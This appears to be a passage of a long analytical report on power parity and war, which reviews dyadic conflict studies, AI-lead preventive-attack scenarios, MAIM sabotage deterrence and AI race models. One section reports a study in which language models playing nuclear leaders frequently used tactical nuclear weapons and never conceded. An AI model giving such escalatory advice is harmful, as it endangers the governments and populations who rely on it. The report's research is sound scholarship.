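The two results come from different comparisons. Inequality looks peaceful in a comparison across pairs because pairs such as the United States and Fiji are very unequal and don't fight. The fixed-effects result concerns what happened when the gap within a given pair widened, which is closer to the question a government faces when it considers whether to catch up with a rival.

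But the second method can't use pairs that never had a dispute, because they offer nothing to compare. The analysis therefore dropped 129,092 observations and kept 20,289, or about 14% of the data. If equality or inequality in power kept some of the dropped pairs at peace, the method misses that effect. It also can't estimate the level of risk at parity, only whether the risk rises or falls as the gap changes.

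Missing data affect both results. Oneal and Russett needed figures for trade and GDP, which were unavailable for most of the pairs that fought in the Korean and Vietnam wars and for most Arab–Israeli pairs. They argue that the missing data bias the results against their own conclusions about democracy and trade. The gaps also leave fewer cases of fighting from which to estimate the effect of differences in power.

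In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) identifies another problem: a ratio doesn't measure size. A pair of tiny states and a pair of superpowers both have a ratio of 1, but the superpowers are far more able to reach each other and have far more to quarrel about. Hegre borrows the *gravity model* from economics and geography, in which two places interact more the larger and closer they are. He finds that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor in studies of pairs of states.

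When the regression controls for the states' size, unequal pairs still appear less prone to conflict. Yet the risk rises when only one state becomes more powerful. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the risk rises with the square root of the product of the two states' power, and falls with the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's, with an exponent of 0.3. If the states start out equal and one quadruples its power, the first effect doubles the risk and the second cuts it by about a third, leaving it 32% higher. A government that looked only at the coefficient on the ratio would wrongly conclude that its buildup had made conflict less likely.

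### Neighbours that became states together

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that parity has any effect. States tend to enter the international system in regional groups, as when seventeen African colonies became independent in 1960. Countries that become independent together often have similar economies, weak governments and unsettled borders, so they are about equal in power and have a lot to fight over. Their relative power changes little afterwards, so parity remains associated with the same conflict-prone regions.

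This could mislead a researcher. Suppose the yearly risk of a dispute is 1% for neighbours that became independent together and 0.1% for every other pair, and relative power has no effect on that risk. Suppose also that 40% of 10,000 observations of those neighbours are at parity, compared with 20% of 90,000 observations of other pairs.

| | New neighbours | Other pairs | Expected disputes | Risk of a dispute |
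|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in power | 4,000 | 18,000 | 58 | 0.26% |
| Unequal | 6,000 | 72,000 | 132 | 0.17% |

Parity seems to raise the risk of war by half, even though it has no effect. Controlling for shared borders wouldn't fully correct this error, because old neighbours with settled borders differ from new neighbours.

Gibler tried several proxies for the conditions under which states entered the system, and each one alone removed the statistical relation between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001. Gibler also found no relation between parity and war in the same period, and credits Marc Hutchison with observing that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions.

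Gibler's finding is the most serious challenge to the claim that parity is dangerous, but it isn't decisive. If the conditions of entry also fixed the states' relative power for good, a regression that includes those conditions has little variation in power left to study and could miss a modest effect. The finding also doesn't support the hypothesis that parity makes war far less likely. If parity and war are unrelated, equal pairs are about as likely to fight as other pairs with similar histories.

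### Distance, large wars and disputes that stay small

Most observations in a dyad-year study, which records each pair of states once per year, concern states with neither a reason nor the means to fight each other. Fogg, whose data set has over 571,000 observations, gives the example of Oman and Venezuela. Fogg objects to sorting pairs into relevant and irrelevant ones, because influence fades gradually with distance, and instead gives each pair a score that combines power and proximity. Geller (1993), in *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads*, studied only established rivals, and considered both the gap in power between them and how it was shifting. Studying only rivals limits the comparison to states with something to fight about, but it can't show whether equal power stops states from becoming rivals.

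Distance also changes the balance of power. Armies become weaker as they move away from home, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding called the *loss-of-strength gradient*. Suppose state A has 100 units of force, state B has 50, and each loses half its strength over the 2,000 km between them. In B's territory, both have 50 units, so they are at parity. In A's territory, A has 100 units and B has 25. A single number for the pair's relative power can't describe both situations. *Power, Parity, and Place*, one of the newest dyadic studies, argues that researchers have generally overlooked this and so missed how relative power is related to disputes.

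Wars with many participants distort the count of warring pairs. If four states fight twelve, the data set can contain up to 48 such pairs, though most of those states joined a war that others had begun. Croco and Teo (2005), in *Assessing the Dyadic Approach to Interstate Conflict Processes*, consider such wars a particular problem for the dyad-year method. The ratio of power between Britain and Bulgaria in 1915 explains very little about why they were at war. Researchers can keep only the pairs that started the fighting, but they then lose data on other states' decisions to join, which can turn a local war into a world war.

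Because wars are rare, many studies count militarized disputes instead. By convention, a war involves at least a thousand battle deaths, while a dispute may involve none. Power might affect the two differently. For example, suppose equal pairs had 20 disputes per 1,000 observations and unequal pairs had 8, and one dispute in each group became a war. A study of disputes would find them 2.5 times as common between equals. A study of escalation would find inequality 2.5 times as dangerous, since 1 in 8 disputes led to war instead of 1 in 20. A study of wars would find no difference. All three would be correct, and some old disagreements may have arisen this way.

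### When war changes the balance

States often arm because they expect to fight, so the prospect of war can change the balance of power that regressions usually treat as a cause of war. Military spending and military personnel are two of the six components of CINC. If a state with half its rival's figure on all six expects a war and doubles its army and its military spending, its score rises from half to about two-thirds of its rival's. A researcher who looks only at the year the war began will therefore record the two states as more equal than they were before the buildup.

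States build up their armies when they expect a war, so researchers usually measure power several years before the conflict. This helps when a war comes suddenly, but less when rivals have been preparing for a decade. Population and industry change more slowly than armies do, so preparations for war distort measures based on them less. But those measures are also a less direct indication of who would win.

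Powell criticizes most studies for leaving out the status quo share. To address this, researchers need a record of what each pair of states was disputing and how much of it each state held, which better data on power can't provide. In a border dispute, they might use the division of the territory, but influence over a third country or a place in an international order has no obvious unit.

### Is the risk near zero at parity?

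The data don't support this part of the hypothesis. Very unequal pairs were safer than more equal ones in Bremer's study, in Oneal and Russett's main analysis, and in Williams's analysis with one row per pair. Gibler's correction removes the difference between equal and unequal pairs, but it doesn't make parity unusually safe. The results most favourable to the hypothesis are Mansfield's curve and Oneal and Russett's comparison of each pair with itself over time, and neither shows a risk close to zero.

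States with roughly equal power have also gone to war. El Salvador and Honduras, two small neighbours with similar resources, fought in 1969. Fogg cites Sushil Kumar's judgment that China and India were nearly equal in power when they fought in 1962.

In one sense the claim is trivially true, because the risk of war for a typical pair of states in a typical year is near zero whatever the balance of power. Beiser-McGrath's figures, discussed earlier, include 62 wars in about 454,800 yearly observations of pairs that did not both have nuclear weapons, or one war per 7,300 observations. It is more useful to ask how dangerous parity is for states that have a reason to fight. Williams estimates that the two equal neighbours have a 0.8% chance of a confrontation each year. If that stayed constant, the chance of at least one confrontation in fifty years would be about a third.

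Even if no pair of states at parity had fought, that would be weak evidence that parity is safer than average. Suppose 5% of Beiser-McGrath's observations, or about 22,700, were at parity and none of those pairs fought. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 22,700, or 1 in 7,600, almost the same as the average for all pairs. A researcher would need several times as many observations at parity, all peaceful, to show that it was much safer than average.

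### A regression that would test the hypothesis

A proper test has to distinguish the power gap between two states from the mismatch between power and wealth. It also has to separate rich states that are weaker than their wealth suggests from rich states that are stronger. Herrera and colleagues' estimate for neighbouring states combined both kinds of mismatch in one number.

For each pair, let p be the richer state's chance of winning and q its share of the pair's wealth. The regression would then be:

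log-odds of war = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>|p − 0.5| + b<sub>2</sub> max(q − p, 0) + b<sub>3</sub> max(p − q, 0) + controls

The first variable measures distance from parity. The second is positive only if the richer state's power falls short of its share of the wealth, and the third only if its power exceeds that share. The controls should include distance, the two states' size, alliances, years of peace, the conditions under which they became states, and how fast p has been changing. The main views predict different coefficients:

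| View | b<sub>1</sub> (distance from parity) | b<sub>2</sub> (richer state too weak for its wealth) | b<sub>3</sub> (richer state too strong for its wealth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Preponderance | Negative | Zero | Zero |
| Powell's model | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| The hypothesis | Positive and larger than b<sub>2</sub> | Positive | Zero or positive |

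For the hypothesis to hold, b<sub>1</sub> must be larger than b<sub>2</sub>. Otherwise, the risk would keep falling as the richer state grew stronger than its rival, and the safest point would be where power matches wealth, as in Powell's model, rather than at parity. Even if the coefficients had the right signs, the researcher would still have to calculate the predicted risk at p = 0.5 for many values of q and check that it stayed close to zero even when one state held nine-tenths of the wealth.

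The test needs separate measures of power and wealth. If the researcher used GDP for both, p would equal q in every pair and there would be no mismatch to study. GDP times GDP per head would be little better as a measure of power, because it makes rich states powerful by definition. A measure such as Souva's, taken a few years before each conflict, would suit p. GDP could stand in for q, though for territorial disputes the division of the disputed land would be better.

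The sample should consist of pairs with a known dispute or a long rivalry, and count only the states that began each war. That leaves perhaps a few dozen wars from which to estimate three main coefficients and several controls. Very few of those wars would be between a rich state and a much stronger rival, so the margin of error for b<sub>2</sub> would probably be wide. Counting disputes as well as wars would narrow it, but the estimate would then be about disputes.

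Carroll and Kenkel have come closest to such a test. They repeated a 2008 analysis by William Reed and colleagues of how power and the distribution of benefits jointly affect conflict, replacing the standard ratio of capabilities with their own scores. Unlike Reed and colleagues, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has a preponderance of power. The second part of the hypothesis predicts this if benefits include wealth. Powell's model also predicts it, so the result can't show whether the safest point is parity or the point where power matches benefits.

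## Whether an AI lead could provoke an attack

An *AI lead* is one state's advantage over another in AI capability, measured in time, performance or computing power. No state has yet gone to war over AI, so historical data can't show how dangerous such a lead is. In the bargaining models, a lead could cause a war by changing a state's chance of winning, its expected future strength, or the harm it would suffer in a fight.

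Much of the debate concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match or outperform people at a broad range of tasks, and *superintelligence*, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

### How an AI lead could become power

One way AI could shift power between rival states is through economic growth. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that power transition theory suits AI because AI affects population, the economy and political capacity, which the theory treats as sources of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a state could enlarge its workforce by acquiring chips. A large population would then be less of an advantage, and a small country with many chips could overtake a big one. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the think tank Center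 for a New American Security, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence through AGI.

Faster growth matters for war because it speeds up power transitions. Suppose a challenger has half the leader's output, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If the challenger grows by 5% a year and the leader by 3%, the challenger catches up in 36 years, and the leader's chance of winning falls by 0.4 percentage points in the first year. If AI raises the challenger's growth to 30%, it catches up in three years, and the first-year fall is 5.4 points. With the costs and patience assumed in the earlier example of preventive war, an expected fall of 4.8 points would be enough to make a leader in this position attack, so a fall of 5.4 points would be too.

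An early lead may not last, however. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. A lead might reinforce itself if AI speeds up AI research, or if the leader spends its profits on more chips. It would be temporary if rivals could copy the leader's models within a few months.

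A second route is military. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine "superweapons" of two strengths. Weaker ones, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, would let a state subdue its rivals in many disputes but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Stronger ones would threaten rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, for example by revealing where their submarines are or by stopping every incoming missile. This would give one state what the paper calls a strategic monopoly.

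Turning an AI lead into military power takes time. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and an army that has learned to use it. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends on politics and organization as much as on technology. The delay is probably shortest for cyberweapons, since they need no new factories.

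Experts disagree about how soon any of this might begin. In the same volume, Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, estimates of when AGI will arrive have quickly become earlier, and a few researchers think it is already here.

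### Four variables behind a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a state might use force to stop a rival's AI programme. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*.

The first is how large, fast and lasting the shift in power is expected to be. A state that is behind can hope to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but it may expect to stay behind for good if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

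The second question is whether an attack would work. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. But an attack may only delay a programme, and a state that gains six months may then have to decide again whether to attack.

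The third is how much the attacker would lose, both in the attack itself and through retaliation. Mueller observes that an attacker would lose very little by using some methods against an AI programme, so it might try them even with a tiny chance of success.

The fourth factor is how inevitable the attacker thinks conflict with its rival is. Conflict here includes extortion as well as war, because a much stronger rival could make unacceptable demands without fighting. A state that expects fair treatment after the balance of power shifts has less reason to attack.

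A rough calculation shows how the variables interact. Suppose a state puts the harm of being dominated by its rival at 100 and the harm of an all-out war at 200. The expected benefit of attacking is then 100 times the chance that the rival would dominate it, times the chance that the attack would prevent this. These numbers are invented:

| Attack | Chance the rival would dominate it | Chance the attack prevents this | Expected benefit | Chance of all-out war | Expected cost |
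|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 | 40 |
| The same strikes, by a state certain of domination | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 | 40 |

Sabotage is worthwhile here even though it usually fails. Missile strikes are worthwhile only for a state that is sure its rival would dominate it and thinks the strikes have a good chance of working. Because the probabilities multiply, doubt about any one of them can prevent an attack.

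This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the passages that Clark quotes, the pressure is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. RAND researchers reached a similarly reassuring conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Besides preventive war, they considered the possibility that a state's leaders would come to believe AI had given them new opportunities for aggression.

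A later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the more surprising finding that states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI has already seen what it can do, while a state without it has to act on a forecast. AGI might also make the leader's attack more effective and its rival's retaliation less harmful. The finding fits the earlier result that the strongest states are the most easily provoked by a loss of power. But it fits the hypothesis badly, because the likely attacker is the stronger and probably the richer state.

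### What leaders believe

All four variables concern expectations, so leaders could start a war over AI even if their expectations are wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which human participants had to advise the US government on the possibility that China would reach AGI first. Those who took the first-mover advantage more seriously were more willing to consider responses that might destabilize relations with China, though people might respond differently in a real crisis.

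Clark argues that informing leaders about how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but may also make a preventive attack more likely. At present, many leaders may be too sceptical to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. It suggests this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate, and notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

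States may also misjudge each other's AI. They can count planes and missiles by satellite, but AI capability is harder to measure, and existing tests are imprecise. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps therefore argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has. Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because a fast race encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

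Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but a race gives each side good reasons for secrecy. Speed shortens the period of ambiguity only by making power shift sooner and more steeply. In the preventive-war models, a steep shift is dangerous even when both sides can see it clearly.

### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

If an AI lead let a state disarm a nuclear rival, the rival would have an enormous incentive to attack first. Fearon doubts that AGI could give a state this ability. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't invade it and depose its government, even with thousands more warheads. Extra wealth from AGI wouldn't change that.

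Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as relative military strength.

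To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 5%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there is a one-in-four chance that at least one survives.

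Fearon suggests that the rival could also respond by using decoys or moving submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. If the rival feared hacking, it could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If the other country's missile defences improved, the rival could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into that country in advance. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

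Fearon therefore sees no good case for panic, intensive arms racing or preventive attacks over AGI. He expects greater dangers from individuals and small groups that use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust.

Critics reply that nobody can know what a superintelligence would be unable to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any ability at all, such as control over enemy leaders' minds, we can no longer discuss policy usefully. This is a reasonable rule for planning, but it doesn't show that such abilities are impossible. His case is strongest against the claim that an AI lead would *soon* make a first strike reliable. A cautious leader would need great confidence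 in a plan that nobody had ever tested before striking first.

The reassurance also has gaps. Countermeasures take time, and Fearon admits that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. A partial improvement in a state's ability to strike first could lead both sides to fear an attack in a crisis, even if neither had planned one. And the argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons, or allies willing to use them.

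For other states, and for less vital territory, AI could affect fighting much as other military technology does. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If several states had AGI, he would expect it to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to increasingly accurate fire.

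Hacking could make war more or less likely. Fearon thinks that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its systems, neither will trust its own plans, which is mildly good for peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the opposite case, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have compromised its forces, and both sides expect to win. Secret advantages are therefore more dangerous than suspected ones, which fits Blainey's account of how states misjudge their relative strength.

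### Deterring an AI race with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the peace through the threat of attack, an arrangement they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first by covertly disrupting model training and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. Each state expects this response and so does not try.

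The rivals would have reason to act because the leading state could dominate them if it succeeded, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. To keep that relationship stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

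Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The United States is the leader in this version, but the logic would be the same if the roles were reversed.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear deterrence may survive | 70% |
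| China will then sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months | China can't trust the US to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying | 60% |
| The US will back down and not risk a world war | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The US may think China is bluffing, or move its AI underground | 60% |

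Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will substantially slow the race. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). War seems most likely in that scenario, but the 17% isn't a forecast of war, because the sabotage could be limited to cyberattacks. Delaney notes that China is less likely to sabotage a rival it expects to escalate, so the second and third claims are not fully independent.

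The main practical difficulty is that AI has no obvious red line. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a state can increase its computing power a little at a time and never give its rivals a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. No rule specifies exactly when NATO would shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. Brundage suggests making the line clearer by having a coalition agree on safety and security standards and threaten only states that seriously violate them.

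The threats may not be mutual either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks. If China destroyed America's best AI project and America destroyed a weaker Chinese one in return, China might consider that a good trade. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse than an attack on the other side's AI, and such a threat might be less believable. It would also need to know whom to punish, which is difficult after a cyberattack or an unexplained fire.

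*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, draws a different lesson and argues against racing at all. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and rivals know it, they have a strong reason to intervene before the leader builds it, by force if necessary. A stronger case for racing therefore also makes racing more dangerous. The argument is persuasive but limited. A government might race without sharing this belief about superintelligence, for example to make money or improve its cyber defences. Its rivals might also be unconvinced, or might lack a practical way to intervene.

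### Resilience and promises

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI rather than build its strategy around winning the race or slowing it down. It would do this mainly by making its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and by developing defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Resilience lowers one of the four variables, the chance that an attack would succeed, and better defences lower another, the harm a rival's AI lead could do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, in place of threats of preventive war.

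Rideout and MAIM call for nearly opposite policies on data centres. MAIM works only if sabotage works, so Delaney observes that its supporters should want data centres in remote places and less than the best possible cybersecurity, while those who prefer American racing should want hardened sites and training spread across many locations. Hardening can also give a rival a reason to act now, if it can sabotage an AI project this year but not next year. Resilience is therefore safest when a state builds it early, before its rivals think that AGI is close. Mueller adds that protection is expensive and that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected.

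The leading state could also ease the commitment problem by making its promises more credible. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement that lacks this rule. But the United States might not want to accept this limit, and rivals would need a way to inspect the models to verify it.

Inspection is difficult because military and civilian AI are often nearly identical. In their chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think a treaty would require states to reveal too many military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that let outsiders tell military systems from civilian ones. Such standards could reassure a rival about weapons already in use, but would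 do less to reassure one that feared a civilian research project might produce superintelligence.

### Which rich state would be most exposed

Powell's mismatch model can illustrate how an AI lead might affect a rich state and a poorer one. Suppose the rich state holds 0.7 of the disputed wealth and influence and at first has a 0.7 chance of winning a war. The probabilities of war come from Powell's formula, with the same assumed costs as before.

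| Situation | Rich state's chance of winning | Mismatch | State that might attack | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI matters | 0.7 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| The rich state leads in AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | Rich state | 0.16 |
| The poorer state takes the lead | 0.4 | 0.3 | Poorer state | 0.21 |
| The rich state has little AI power | 0.1 | 0.6 | Poorer state | 0.25 |

The rich state with little AI power is the most exposed, as the second part of the hypothesis predicts. The risk would rise to 0.6 if its institutions prevented it from making concessions. An oil exporter without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would fit the description if its neighbour had automated its army.

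The first part of the hypothesis has less support. As the poorer state catches up, the two pass through parity, where the mismatch is already 0.2 and the risk of war is 0.16, the same as when the rich state leads in AI.

The table also leaves out fear of decline, which can lead the state that expects to weaken to attack first. If the rich state expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to 0.4, the loss is about seven times what would provoke a preventive attack in the earlier example. Even if the rich state takes the lead, its poorer rival expects its own chance to fall from 0.3 to 0.1, more than twice the loss that would provoke it to attack. So a rich state that sees a rival about to take the lead may attack before the shift and may be attacked after it.

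The chances of winning in this table are guesses, because nobody has measured how an AI lead changes the odds in a war. The share of 0.7 is also invented. For the United States and China, it would have to combine things like the status of Taiwan and influence in Asia, which have no common unit. The assumed costs of war affect the results most. If both states have a secure second strike, all-out war is so destructive that the risk in the model falls to zero in every row.

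Wealth from AI might also be hard to take by force. An invader could easily wreck a chip factory or drive away the engineers who run it. A trained model is a file that a spy can copy, so a state that wants one has an easier option than war. This reduces the motive for conquest but not for sabotage, which aims to stop a rival's project rather than own it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

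Since researchers can't observe governments in an AGI crisis, some have experimented with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent was not told.

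The games were far more violent than nuclear history. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice after accidents escalated an already extreme choice. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed off only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

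Some scenarios set a rising power against a declining one. Payne reports strong support for power transition theory, because rising powers escalated faster and declining ones cited the need to protect their position. In all of these games, the models' explanations included the need to act before an opportunity disappeared or the balance shifted.

This is weak evidence for the theory, because the instructions supplied much of the reasoning. In one game Claude, playing the rising power, justified a bold move by saying that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The instructions therefore removed a rising state's usual reason to wait. The models were also probably trained on books about power transitions and nuclear strategy, so they may have reproduced what people have written about such crises, whether or not governments behave that way.

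Small changes in the situation also had very large effects. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the story. The study covered only 21 games and three models, so different scenarios might have produced quite different rates.

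The models also had no cities or families to lose and no generals who might refuse an order. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. A government that asked such a model what to do about a rival's AI project might get advice to escalate, particularly if it described the decision as its last chance.

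## How the size of an AI lead affects risk-taking

Most formal models of AI races describe how a state's position in the race affects the care it takes over safety, and leave out attacks by one state on another. A system built in haste could cause a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental war or an AI that nobody can control. A larger lead can move the risk of such an accident and the risk of a deliberate war in opposite directions.

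The models share a *safety–performance trade-off*. A state can reduce the risk of disaster by testing its AI for longer, limiting what the AI may do, or waiting until researchers understand it better. Each of these measures slows the state down or leaves it with a less capable system, which lowers its chance of winning the race.

### An early model in which equal rivals take the least care

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

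A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth about 0.2 to the laggard. Losing is also worth 0.2, because the leader has a 0.4 chance of success and the laggard values that success at 0.5. The laggard therefore has no reason to cut corners further. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which gives these risks of disaster:

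| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

Parity is the most dangerous point here, whereas under the hypothesis about war it is the safest. But disaster is certain at parity because of the extreme assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Each of two equal teams can therefore always gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

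### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can wait for a technology to become safer. Each state has a low, middle or high level of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. At the high level, the technology is safe and certain to work. Below that, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build, and a state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount equal to its enmity, which is below 1.

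Suppose the leader is at the middle level and the laggard at the low one. If the leader deploys the weaker version, it has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard deploys the only version it has, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Each state has a 1% chance per period of gaining a level. The next table shows the model's results with these numbers. Where the states could settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, the table shows the safest.

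| Enmity | What the laggard does while behind | Risk of disaster with one state ahead | Risk if both are at the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the race is safer when one state is ahead, because both states then wait. Two equal states would each deploy the weaker version for fear that the other would win. At an enmity of 0.9, a race between equals is much safer. A state that is behind has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys, and a 3% chance of winning. It deploys anyway, because disaster is only 0.1 worse for it than losing. The risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by about 0.011, while the chance of winning instead of losing raises it by 0.027. If it caught up, it could deploy a far safer system with a better chance of winning.

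The laggard also stops gambling if it falls too far behind. With a 1% chance of winning, the gamble would be worth only 0.009, too little to justify the risk. The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one that is close enough to have some chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and his co-authors compare this motive to the incentive for preventive attack.

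They also find that better safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, but hold back if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race. This matters less at high enmity, because the states may be deploying their riskiest systems anyway.

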